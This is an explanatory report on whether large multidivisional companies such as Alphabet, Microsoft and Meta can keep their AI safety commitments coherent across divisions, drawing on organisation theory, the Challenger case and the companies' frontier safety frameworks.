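# Whether Multidivisional Companies Can Keep Coherent AI Safety Commitments

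## What is a multidivisional company, and what has it promised about AI safety?

A multidivisional company is a firm whose divisions each run their own business, under a headquarters that sets policy and allocates money. Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, SpaceX and Alibaba are among the largest developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and all have this form or something close to it. They all sell a good deal besides AI, and most have made public promises about how they will test, limit, disclose or withhold their AI systems. Headquarters usually makes these promises, but the people who build and release the products work in divisions, under managers responsible for sales and profits. It is an open question how much the promises affect what those people do.

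The multidivisional form is about a century old. General Motors and DuPont, an explosives maker that had moved into paint and other chemicals, adopted it in the early 1920s, and by 1960 it had become the usual structure for large, diversified American companies. At General Motors, headquarters set overall strategy and decided how much capital each division got, while Chevrolet, Buick and Cadillac ran their own car businesses and answered for their own profits. Within Chevrolet, a group of engineers, which a software firm would call a product team, got a particular car ready for sale. If headquarters had announced that every General Motors car would pass a certain brake test, nobody at headquarters would have fitted the brakes. The company would have kept its promise only if engineers in each division carried it out and somebody noticed when one division didn't.

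A holding company looks like a multidivisional company from outside, but its businesses are more loosely tied. A small head office watches the finances of businesses that are separate legal entities, and sometimes owns only part of them. Virgin is organized this way, so a pledge from its head office would have little effect until each company adopted it. At the other extreme, some labs have a single main business. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly sell access to models they train themselves, so the executives who sign a safety promise also run, more or less directly, the teams it concerns. Real companies mix these forms. Alphabet is legally a holding company, but most of its general-purpose AI work happens inside one subsidiary, Google, which has divisions of its own.

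### Who trains the models and who ships them

At Alphabet, Google DeepMind trains the AI models. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis, who had led the division, told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Koray Kavukcuoglu would run it and report to Pichai, while Hassabis would become its chair. Kavukcuoglu oversees the Gemini models and the Gemini app, which has more than 950 million monthly users. Other parts of Google build on the same models, including Search, with its AI Overviews and AI Mode, and Cloud, which sells to businesses. Google DeepMind therefore supplies models to the rest of the company and also ships a large product itself.

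Microsoft splits the work differently. Mustafa Suleyman heads Microsoft AI, which trains the company's own models, while Charles Lamanna and Jacob Andreou run Copilot, its AI assistant. Andreou reports to chief executive Satya Nadella and has only a secondary reporting relationship, or "dotted line", to Suleyman (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft's Ryan Roslansky To Exit, Copilot Maker Shifts Leadership*). Copilot uses a router that sends each task to a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft AI (Parekh, 2026, *Microsoft’s Copilot evolving to ‘a Costco of AI’*). A Microsoft product team may therefore ship a product that runs on a model another company trained and tested. The team may also be tiny. Cowork, one of Microsoft's products, has 11 developers in a company of 223,000 (Arshad, 2026, *Microsoft's 11-developer Cowork team is CEO Satya Nadella's template for a company*).

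Meta trains its models in Meta Superintelligence Labs, under its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang. According to *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026), the company launched an assistant app called Muse in September 2026 and Muse Wonder, the lab's first model that Meta calls frontier-class, in October. Meta also offers AI features inside Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, its older and far larger businesses. According to *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026), in June it also had an Applied AI unit of about 6,500 people, some of them engineers the company had drafted to label data.

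Amazon changed course during 2026. In June, *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reported that Peter DeSantis, Amazon's AI chief, had conceded that its models "haven't been at the frontier". By the end of July, Amazon had shut its AGI Lab, begun to wind down most of its Nova models, and moved resources to a team called Frontier Model Research under Pieter Abbeel, according to *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026). In December it presented Ergo, a model that customers can download and modify. Its cloud unit, Amazon Web Services, is the group's main seller of AI and also sells other developers' models, including Chinese ones, according to *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026).

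SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company, got its AI business by acquiring xAI, which makes the Grok models and chatbot and had earlier absorbed the social network X. This arrangement is more like a holding company than the others are, because xAI already had its own products and safety documents when SpaceX acquired it. The Chinese group Alibaba launched the Qwen models through its cloud division in 2023 and has since used them in cloud services, office software, shopping and a consumer assistant.

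These organizational charts change often. Amazon closed a lab within the year, and Microsoft said in September that it would go from three reporting segments to two, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Changes Reporting Structure To Reflect Shift To AI* (2026). If a promise depends on one named team or executive, a reorganization can leave nobody responsible for it, even if nobody decided to drop it.

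### What the companies have promised

The broadest promises are company principles, such as the AI principles Google published in 2018. Principles cover every division in theory, but they give a product team little guidance on whether a given launch may go ahead. Companies fill this gap with internal rules. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, for example, guides engineering teams in identifying potential harms, measuring how often they occur and building in protections.

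In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained a common set of promises from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September and Apple in July 2024, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. The text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight points. The companies promised to:

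1. have insiders and outsiders attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming"), with attention to biological, chemical and cyber risks;
2. work toward sharing information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. guard unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft and insiders;
4. reward third parties who find and report flaws;
5. give users a way to tell that sound or images came from AI;
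6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and what uses suit them;
7. give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change.

The companies said they intended the promises to last until regulation covered substantially the same ground.

A scope clause narrows these promises. Those that mention particular models apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Amazon's Titan as examples of released models. The word "current" is ambiguous. If it means July 2023, the clause covers nearly every major model released since. If the frontier moves with the industry, the clause covers only a model that beats all its rivals, and a company in second place does not have to red-team or report. Amazon would be well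 placed to use the second reading, given what DeSantis said about its models. Wang and colleagues point out that for the September signatories, the model promises apply instead to anything more powerful than the company's own most advanced model. Under either wording, a division that builds a new product on last year's model may have no model-specific duty.

The second common set is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK and South Korean governments announced at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Nine of the first sixteen signatories were American: Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, IBM, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection AI and xAI. The rest were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, the Technology Innovation Institute and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February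 2025, as MLex (2025) reported.

These promises go further than the White House ones on severe risks. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced by AGORA, commits each signatory to assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how it will keep below them. If it can't keep below them, it must not develop or deploy the model. Each signatory must also keep improving its methods, report publicly on how it carries out the commitments, and explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part. It need not report information that would increase risk or give away sensitive commercial details to a disproportionate degree. One of the eight commitments concerns the company's internal organization and requires signatories to set up accountability frameworks and assign roles, responsibilities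 and sufficient resources. The text does not specify which parts of a company those roles must cover, or who may overrule the head of a division.

The Seoul signatories also agreed to publish safety frameworks, which are a company's own rules for finding and reducing severe risks from its frontier models, before the next summit, in France in February 2025. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. All twelve are Seoul signatories, so by that count the other eight signatories had not produced a framework.

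| Group | White House commitments | Seoul commitments | Safety framework in METR's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Google, July 2023 | Google, May 2024 | Google DeepMind |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | May 2024 | Microsoft |
| Meta | July 2023 | May 2024 | Meta |
| Amazon | July 2023 | May 2024 | Amazon |
| SpaceX | no | xAI, May 2024 | xAI |
| Alibaba | no | no | none |

The table lists Google as the Seoul signatory, but the framework written to fulfill that promise is in the name of one division. At SpaceX, both the signature and the framework are xAI's, and xAI signed while it was still a separate company.

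Microsoft (2023) published fourteen commitments in the week of the White House announcement, covering every level of the company. It pledged to apply a US government risk management framework across the whole firm, and to write a safety plan before training any highly capable model. For high-risk applications, it promised to choose red-teamers who are independent of the product teams. The narrowest commitments apply to single products. Microsoft promised to attach a signed record of origin to AI-generated images from Designer and Bing Image Creator, and to complete the engineering by the end of 2023. This promise binds few people, but it is easy to verify because anyone can make an image and inspect it.

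### When a commitment is coherent

In this report, a safety commitment is coherent if it applies in every division, someone can stop a division that breaks it, and outsiders can check compliance. A coherent commitment can still be weak, and it can change over time. Under the Seoul text, signatories may revise their approach as the science develops if they explain the revision publicly. A headquarters that loosens a rule for every division lowers its standard but keeps the commitment coherent, while one that keeps the rule and lets a single division ignore it does not.

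A commitment that covers "every division" can only mean every division that does the thing in question. A promise to label synthetic images doesn't apply to a team that makes payroll software. The difficult cases for AI arise when a company offers a model it didn't build. When Microsoft's Copilot uses an Anthropic model, or Amazon's cloud unit sells a Chinese one, it is unclear whether Microsoft or Amazon is deploying one of "their" frontier systems under the Seoul commitments. Microsoft faced a version of this problem in 2023. It promised to refer customers to OpenAI's red-teaming results for OpenAI models sold through its Azure cloud service, and to have outside experts test powerful models it might train itself. Wang and colleagues see the same difficulty in the White House commitments, which give identical duties to companies at different points in the supply chain, and they recommend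 writing separate commitments for each layer.

A chief executive, a board, a regulator, or a launch review (an internal check that a model or product must pass before release) could have the power to stop a division. Being able to give advice is not enough. Microsoft's promise to use red-teamers from outside the product team does guard against teams judging their own work, but it only gives those testers a role in helping to identify, measure and reduce harms, with no say over whether the product ships.

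The White House commitments did worst on outside checking. On the day they were announced, the Associated Press reported that some of the promises called for third-party oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable, in a story PBS published as *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023). Nobody set up a mechanism to monitor compliance afterwards. Wang and colleagues tried to assess compliance from public documents. They broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all sixteen signatories on what each company had itself published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. On protecting model weights it was 17%, with eleven companies at zero. These figures measure disclosure more than conduct. A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a company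 may have good reasons not to disclose how it guards its weights. Apart from the sixth promise, on public reporting, the signatories had never promised to publish proof of compliance.

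## Why might a division ignore a promise made by headquarters?

Wang and colleagues could score what companies had disclosed, but public documents seldom show whether a product team ran the tests its chief executive promised. Organization theorists have given several reasons why a team might not run them. Economists among them have mostly studied who bears the burden of a decision and who benefits from it, while sociologists have mostly studied how policies and warnings are passed through a large organization. Few of their explanations require anyone to act in bad faith. An opposing theory is that a large corporate group is unusually well placed to make its divisions keep a promise.

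### What headquarters delegates and what it monitors

Companies did not adopt the multidivisional form to weaken control from the top. The business historian Alfred Chandler, in *Strategy and Structure* (1962), traced how it replaced an older arrangement in which one department handled all manufacturing, another all sales, and so on. The economist Oliver Williamson explains in *Microanalytic Business History* that as companies with the older arrangement grew, top managers could no longer cope with the volume and complexity of the decisions that reached them, and department heads sometimes pursued their own aims at the company's expense. The new form left operations to the division heads and gave monitoring and planning to a general office of senior executives and staff.

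Chandler thought the multidivisional form succeeded because it freed top executives from routine work and gave them time and information for long-term planning. An executive with no operating duties was also "less likely to reflect the position of just one part of the whole". This matters for safety because someone at headquarters ought to care about a harm that would fall on the entire group. In *The functions of the HQ unit in the multibusiness firm*, Chandler (1991) later described the basic jobs of headquarters as creating value and preventing loss, and a safety commitment seems to belong under preventing loss.

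The same design puts headquarters at a distance from the work. Williamson compares the multidivisional company to "a miniature capital market", in which headquarters moves cash toward the divisions that will earn the most from it, much as an investor would. An investor looks at revenue, costs and forecasts, which don't reveal a skipped safety test until something goes wrong. Until then, skipping the test may make the division's figures look better. A holding company, which in Williamson's account has hardly any general office, can monitor even less. Headquarters may also become more distant as a company grows. Collis et al., in *The Size and Role of Corporate Headquarters in Multinational Companies*, found that headquarters has less influence over operating units as a multinational spreads geographically, though it is less clear that the same happens when a company adds products.

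### Pay for what can be measured

A division's managers may neglect testing even if headquarters cares about it and tells every division so. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why with a mathematical model of a worker who has several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. A bonus for the measured duties affects what the worker works on as well as how hard. For example, critics of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores say that it leads to more drilling in basic skills and less attention to curiosity and creative thinking.

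Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model also applies to a division manager who splits time between shipping products, *t*₁, and safety testing, *t*₂. The burden of the work on the manager, *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂), depends only on the total, so time spent on one task makes time for the other more burdensome. The manager receives a fixed salary plus a bonus, at rate α₁ for measured shipping and α₂ for measured testing. A manager will do some of both only if an extra hour earns the same either way, so α₁ must equal α₂. If nobody can measure the testing, α₂ is in effect zero, and a headquarters that wants any testing done must set α₁ to zero too and pay a flat salary.

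Holmstrom and Milgrom assume, reasonably, that people on a flat salary will still do some work and don't much mind how the employer divides it up. They illustrate the result with a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the job is finished on time, but can't measure the contractor's care and attention to detail. If a careless job is worthless, the best contract has no bonus for punctuality, even when the contractor is indifferent to risk. Any such bonus would lead the contractor to put all their effort into meeting the deadline.

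The result is this stark because, in the model, the tasks compete fully for the worker's attention. When work on one task makes the other easier, rewarding the measured task can also help the unmeasured one. Some software testing is like this, since a team that catches crashes early may ship sooner. Testing whether an AI model would help someone make a weapon probably does much less to speed up a launch.

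There is some evidence that employers behave as the model implies, though it comes from fast food rather than AI. At chains such as McDonald's and Burger King, managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no bonus based on sales or profit. Franchisees, who own the future value of their restaurants, paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom infer that the chains kept managers' incentives weak so that managers would look after things that are hard to measure. By that logic, a large profit bonus rewards a division head like a franchisee, even though the reputation at stake belongs to the group.

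An employer who can't measure a duty can also restrict the alternatives to it. The two economists see the rigid rules of bureaucracies partly as a sensible response to poor measurement. A launch review that can block a release works this way, because it removes the reward for skipping the test.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a division is about to launch an AI product. A safety test would delay the launch and cost the division $20 million. Without the test, there is a 2% chance that the product will cost the group $3 billion in lawsuits, fines and lost customers across all its businesses. The test would reduce that chance to 0.5%.

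The test costs $20 million and cuts the group's expected loss by $45 million, from $60 million to $15 million, so the group as a whole should want it. But suppose the division bears only 10% of the harm, and other divisions and the group's central budget absorb the rest. The division then skips the test because it would spend $20 million to gain $4.5 million.

More generally, a division that looks only at its own accounts will test when

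*s* × Δ*p* × *H* > *c*

where *s* is its share of the harm, Δ*p* the reduction in the chance of harm, *H* the size of the harm and *c* the cost of the test to the division. Here the break-even share is 20/45, or about 44%. A division that bore more than that would test without being told to. Below that share, the test would still happen if someone outside the division could block the launch and had to answer for the whole group's losses.

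Headquarters might take a long time to notice the problem. An untested launch causes no serious harm 98 times in 100, so a division that launched ten such products would have about an 82% chance of causing none. Executives who watched only the results would usually see a division that ships early and beats its targets. The $3 billion also includes only the group's own losses. If outsiders suffer harm that the company never pays for, a division that acted entirely in the group's interest could still test less than the public interest requires.

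### Policies that stay on paper

In the example, the division knows what the test would achieve and decides against it. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan (1977) described how the same outcome can come about less deliberately. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, they argued that organizations adopt many of their policies, job titles and programmes because society expects them to. These bring legitimacy, and with it money and support, whether or not they improve the work. One of their examples is that organizations added safety programmes as safety became a public issue.

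A general rule often fits a particular piece of work badly, and following it exactly can be expensive. But the organization would lose its legitimacy if it openly abandoned the rule. So it keeps the rule as official policy while daily practice departs from it, a lasting gap that Meyer and Rowan call decoupling.

A gap between what headquarters promises and what a division does can last for years without anyone lying about it. Managers delegate to professionals, set vague goals and avoid collecting data that would expose the gap. Meyer and Rowan give the example of hospitals that try to ignore information on cure rates. People inside the organization assume that their colleagues are competent and acting in good faith. Close inspection would insult those colleagues, so inspections become ceremonial. Boards, accrediting agencies and government bodies often go along by accepting credentials at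 face value. Meyer and Rowan deny that the good faith is fraudulent, since the people involved often work hard behind the scenes to make things come out well.

In the invented example, the division might run a shortened test that costs $1 million and leaves the risk at 2%. The division's records would show a completed safety test, and headquarters could truthfully report that every product had passed one.

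Decoupling is less likely where outsiders can easily judge the output. Meyer and Rowan put producers of goods that customers can readily evaluate at one end of a scale and organizations like schools nearer the other. AI companies don't fit neatly on this scale, because customers soon find out whether an assistant is fast and useful but can hardly tell whether its maker properly tested whether it would help with biological weapons. A company could therefore manage product quality strictly while its testing for severe risks drifted from its policy. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) note in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* that researchers have reported broadly similar gaps in AI ethics work.

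In a 1976 paper on schools and universities, the psychologist Karl Weick proposed that the parts of an organization often affect one another only weakly and infrequently, a condition known as loose coupling. Weick (1988), in *Loose Coupling*, recalled that theorists at the time portrayed organizations as more unified, stable and responsive than they were. If Weick was right, a promise made at headquarters may have little effect on a division even when the division isn't resisting headquarters.

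Loose ties also have advantages, because they let parts of an organization adapt to local conditions, notice things and try something new. An organization can be tight in some respects and loose in others, so a company that strictly enforces its budgets may still treat a safety rule as optional. Weick conceded that the concept of loose coupling had produced more discussion than research and needed a central hypothesis. So far, the concept is more useful for describing a company after the fact than for predicting which of its promises will fail.

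### How a warning loses its force

At NASA, people followed safety procedures closely and still missed the danger. The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, had advised against launching below 53°F because cold could weaken the rubber O-rings sealing the rockets' joints. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the firm's managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F.

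The sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers made a disastrous mistake in launching the shuttle but committed no misconduct. Engineers had seen O-ring damage on earlier flights, analysed it and judged it acceptable. Some of the next flights had less damage or none, which seemed to confirm that the engineers understood the problem. Each decision made sense to the people who made it, and over the years they came to treat a defect as normal.

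NASA's Flight Readiness Review should have caught the danger of the O-ring erosion. It had four tiers and was formal, adversarial and open to all. But its senior members depended on the project groups for engineering data and analysis, so they ratified the groups' own judgment. Vaughan's *System Effects* uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organization's structure can obscure the seriousness of a problem from the people responsible for oversight. Nobody had to conceal anything, because people throughout the agency knew that the O-rings eroded and had also come to believe it was safe to fly with them.

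NASA's internal safety staff couldn't correct that belief. They depended on the agency for money and authority, had lost personnel to budget cuts, and couldn't run their own tests. An outside safety panel was independent but inspected too rarely. After the accident, a presidential commission called for a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over all safety staff. NASA created the office, but each space centre kept its own safety organization under the centre's director, and safety funding still came from the activities being overseen. Seventeen years after Challenger, NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, to damage from foam debris, another known defect that it had come to accept.

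The board that investigated Columbia found largely the same organizational causes that Vaughan had found earlier. This agreement is weaker evidence than an independent finding would be, because Vaughan worked on the board's staff and the board compared its evidence with her findings. NASA, a public agency, also had no profit bonuses, but it did have schedules to meet and budgets to defend. Its shuttle project managers felt more accountable to their own space centre than to the director of the shuttle programme. A product manager at a large AI company may likewise feel more accountable to their division than to headquarters.

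Structural secrecy changes the figures in the invented example. Suppose several products have launched without trouble, and the team now sincerely believes that the test would cut the risk only from 0.3% to 0.1%. On those figures, the test is worth $6 million to the whole group but costs $20 million, so headquarters, relying on the team's estimate, would agree to skip it. Making the division bear all of the harm wouldn't help. A right to block the launch would help only if its holder had an independent source of information.

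### Why a large group might keep its promises better

Williamson also provides much of the opposing argument. Williamson (1975), in *Markets and Hierarchies*, defines dealings inside a hierarchy as involving some form of subordination. Headquarters can give a division orders rather than bargain with it as it would with a supplier. Williamson (1972), in *Antitrust Enforcement and the Modern Corporation*, says headquarters can back its orders with control over hiring, promotion, pay and the division's budget, and with a closer view of the division's performance than any outside buyer could get.

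Nobody has quite this much control over the head of a single-business lab, who answers to a board and to investors. Williamson thought outside investors were poor at correcting local problems because they know too little about what goes on inside the company, and because replacing the management is drastic and expensive. A division head has a superior who can look at the records and act early, in small steps. In the invented example, headquarters could charge half of any harm to the division's accounts. The test would then be worth $22.5 million to the division, which would choose to run it.

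A large company can also spread the cost of a specialist testing laboratory across, say, ten products that need it. If a shared laboratory could prepare the test in advance and cut the cost of delay from $20 million to $4 million, even a division that bore only 10% of the harm would gain slightly by testing.

A large group also has more to lose. Suppose the division in the example were an independent company, and the same accident would cost it only $300 million because it had no sister businesses to harm. The test would be worth $4.5 million to this company, which would also skip it. Inside the group, however, the other $2.7 billion is a loss to people with authority over the division, so they have a reason to insist on the test. If the independent company would instead lose the full $3 billion, it would have the stronger reason to run the test, because the executives deciding whether to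 test would bear the whole loss.

A company with large profits from other divisions can wait three months for a test result, while a start-up may run out of money first. But a product manager whose bonus depends on this quarter's launch could still lose it, so this advantage helps only if headquarters adjusts the manager's target when it orders the delay.

Some departures from a central rule may be improvements. Meyer and Rowan point out that general rules are often inappropriate to specific situations, and Weick counted sensitivity to local conditions among the benefits of loose ties. A team that builds a tutoring product for children may know far more about how children misuse it than a central office whose checklist is mostly about cyberattacks. If the team replaces the checklist with a better test, the product gets safer even though the company's commitment becomes less coherent. Breaking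 a rule is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that a division was careless.

In a footnote, Williamson limited his case for large groups to companies with a strong general office and sensitive internal controls. His argument is about using capital efficiently, and it gives no reason to think that executives will use the same powers for safety. If headquarters wants the launch as badly as the division does, it will leave those powers unused. Williamson also remarked that records of organizational innovations mostly cover the successes, and that theorists understood bureaucratic failures less well than market failures.

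### What the cases can test

Almost any of these explanations could account for a skipped test. Telling them apart requires finding out what people in the division knew, who stood to gain, and what headquarters did when it learned of the breach.

| Explanation | What the cases should show if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters monitors money and little else | Executives have detailed figures on sales and few on testing, and learn of breaches from outsiders or after harm | Executives routinely collect test results from every division and act on them |
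| Pay and harm are misaligned | Teams cut tests where launch targets are tight and the harm would fall elsewhere, and resume them when pay or blocking power changes | Teams under heavy launch pressure test as thoroughly as others, or teams that would bear most of the harm skip tests anyway |
| Decoupling | Companies publish similar policies but differ widely in practice, and keep inspections shallow | A company invites searching inspections and changes or stops launches because of them |
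| Loose coupling | The same company enforces budgets tightly and safety rules loosely, and local practices vary for local reasons | Divisions follow safety rules as uniformly as they follow budgets |
| Structural secrecy | The product team knew of the problem and thought it minor, and reviewers relied on the team's analysis | Decision-makers had independent evidence of serious danger, understood it and launched anyway |
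| Strong headquarters | Headquarters stops launches at a cost to the division, penalizes managers who break the rule, and does better than single-business labs on the same measures | Headquarters has full control of budgets and jobs, knows of repeated breaches and does nothing |

More than one explanation may apply in the same company. For example, a bonus for early launches gives a team a motive to judge its own product favorably, and the team then passes its optimistic estimate up to reviewers who have no other estimate to compare it with.

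The available cases are also a biased sample. Most became public through leaks, lawsuits, resignations or accidents, which expose failures. When headquarters quietly stops a launch, outsiders rarely learn about it, so the public record tends to make headquarters look weaker than it is.

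## What do the written safety policies require of product teams?

Product teams at Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon work under two sets of written rules. Each company has a safety framework that covers a few severe risks from its most capable models, such as help with building biological weapons. Broader company rules cover other risks and far more products. The frameworks are public and fairly detailed, but the companies publish much less about the broader rules, including who may refuse a launch under them. A division could therefore comply with its company's framework and still release a product that nobody had tested for severe risks in its finished form.

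### Google reviews models and products separately

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. It sets "Critical Capability Levels", points at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm. A model reaches one of these levels if it gives people with modest resources enough extra help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to raise expected harm on a severe scale. Other levels concern cyberattacks, the manipulation of people and the automation of AI research. Version 3.1 added a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe.

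Google tests each new frontier model against these levels before its first release outside the company. If the model reaches none of them, Google treats the risk as acceptable. If it reaches one, the developers add safeguards and estimate the remaining risk. For the higher tier, they must also write a safety case, an argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable. An "appropriate governance function" then decides whether to allow the release.

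The framework doesn't identify that function. Its three-sentence governance section calls the internal structure "well-established and comprehensive" but names no committee, post or division. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment. The omission matters because the text allows for a reviewer inside Google DeepMind, who would be judging colleagues' work, or one at headquarters, who might be able to overrule the division.

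Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published two months earlier, is more specific. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves the release of models, so this forum is probably all or part of the governance function. Applications built on the models instead go through launch software, centralized expert risk reviews and various specialized application forums. Google writes that these reviews confirm that a launch meets its standards. It doesn't explain which forum handles which product, or who decides when a forum and a division disagree.

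The same report describes an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board. The council covers technical safety, among other subjects, and its role is to give "perspectives and recommendations" on the long-term effects of AI with the full range of human abilities. Directors who sit on it may learn things they would otherwise miss, but Google's description doesn't mention any power over particular launches.

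Google's product rules can still be demanding. When Google let Gemini carry out tasks in the Chrome browser, it added a second AI model to block actions the user didn't intend and required human confirmation for purchases and social media posts. These protections address hijacked agents and mistaken payments, which the severe-risk framework mostly doesn't cover. The Chrome team may have faced stricter rules on those problems than on any risk the framework does cover.

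The framework's best-known exception, in a footnote, lets the governance function waive the capability assessment for a low-risk external release, such as one to a few trusted testers. The function must first find the release acceptable even if the model has reached a dangerous level. The glossary limits such releases to small, private ones, so a public release wouldn't qualify just because Google called it "experimental", as it did with Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025.

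The rule on later versions probably affects more products. A new version needs another capability assessment only if it is materially more capable and Google also believes that the gain could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. The second condition relies heavily on the judgment of people who have already approved the model once. If a rival has released a similarly capable model with few safeguards, Google may also count that in favour of releasing its own, because doing so would add less risk. This reasoning has some merit, but it allows one company's lax release to lower the standard at another.

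Google reviews the framework and its own adherence to it at least once a year, and "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the result. The framework does not commit Google to publishing that review. For Gemini 3, Google did publish a report on the model's results against the capability levels, and it gave the UK AI Security Institute early access and obtained assessments from independent evaluators, including Apollo Research. But the framework calls for outside involvement only "where required or appropriate", so Google could do less next time without violating it.

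### Microsoft names the people who decide

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, updated in February 2026, applies to any model that counts as a frontier model under laws such as the European Union's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act. Because the law sets the definition, a division can't exempt its model by deciding that it isn't a frontier model. But if legislators narrowed those laws, the framework's scope would narrow too.

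The framework also covers some fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts an existing model. It applies when Microsoft fine-tunes its own or another company's model using more than a third of the computation used to train the original. When Microsoft doesn't know how much computation another developer used, it assumes 10²⁵ operations, so the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Adapting a model to one product usually takes far less than the threshold.

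For models in scope, Microsoft first tests general abilities such as scientific reasoning and software engineering, because these tend to precede dangerous ones. It repeats these tests during and after initial training, after later training and before deployment, and at least every six months. A model that shows frontier abilities then gets a deeper assessment, which rates it low, medium, high or critical on three of the five dangerous capabilities Microsoft tracks. The other two, loss of control and harmful manipulation, have no rating scale yet. A model rates high on biological weapons, for example, if it would meaningfully help someone with a general scientific education to develop and deliver a known threat. Microsoft must bring a high or critical rating down to medium or low before deployment, and must pause development and deployment if it can't.

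Under Section 5, staff send the test results and a recommendation on deployment to the Executive Officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance programme, "or their delegates", who make the final decision. The people who write the recommendation have to argue that the risk is now low or medium, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the safeguards and documentation allow a secure release. The officers or delegates must also judge whether those people tried in good faith to find out what the model can do.

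That last duty is unusual. It addresses the reliance on project groups' analysis that weakened NASA's reviews, as does a rule that experts independent of the model's developers decide whether to bring in outside evaluators. The weakness of Section 5 is that it doesn't limit who an officer's delegates may be, so an officer could in principle delegate the decision to someone in the division that wants the launch. Internal audit and the board oversee the framework, and employees can report concerns anonymously.

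These officers make decisions about models, and Microsoft says the framework governs its "first party frontier model development". A Copilot feature that runs on an OpenAI or Anthropic model falls outside the framework unless Microsoft has heavily fine-tuned the model, however capable the model is.

Such a feature still comes under Microsoft's broader AI governance programme, which covers every model and system the company develops or deploys. The programme's main rulebook for engineers is the Responsible AI Standard. The version Microsoft published in 2022 requires product teams to complete an impact assessment early in development, have it reviewed, and update it at least once a year and before each new stage of release. Teams must refer sensitive uses, such as those that could injure someone or affect a person's legal position, to a central Office of Responsible AI. The Standard therefore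 applies directly to product teams, wherever their model came from. However, it covers a broad range of harms and has no equivalent of the framework's rating scale for biological weapons.

### Meta, Amazon and the others

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* connects models and products more explicitly than Google's or Amazon's framework does. Meta published the second version on April 8, 2026, according to its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Every new launch across the company must pass a risk review, which also verifies that the promised safeguards are in place. A separate internal governance function oversees product teams' compliance, and the board oversees compliance for the company as a whole. Meta calls this a "Lines of Defense" model, which usually separates the teams doing the work from the staff who oversee risk and the auditors who check both.

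The Chief AI Officer decides whether to deploy a frontier model. One passage allows either that officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk to approve deployment, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. The director works under the Chief AI Officer, who also runs the lab that trains the models.

Two of Meta's rules leave product teams some discretion. Minor changes to a model, including added tools, keep the model's existing risk rating even if they make it more capable in a dangerous area. A significant change that materially increases such capabilities, such as adding code execution or tools for biological analysis, calls for a new public report. The first rule doesn't specify who decides whether a change is minor, and the team that made the change will often know most about it.

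The other rule covers trials on a limited percentage of users, which Meta calls controlled deployments. In an app with a billion users, a trial on 1% would reach ten million people. These trials need only a preliminary assessment, and only if the model is reasonably likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than models in earlier trials or releases. If the assessment finds materially higher risk, Meta must add safeguards before the trial goes ahead.

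Meta also gives some figures that outsiders could check. On BioTIER, a test of whether a model refuses requests that could support biological weapons work, Meta's example standard is at least 80% refusals or safe answers, and 40% when testers use typical methods of getting around safeguards. Because Meta published these figures, readers who find 40% low can object to it.

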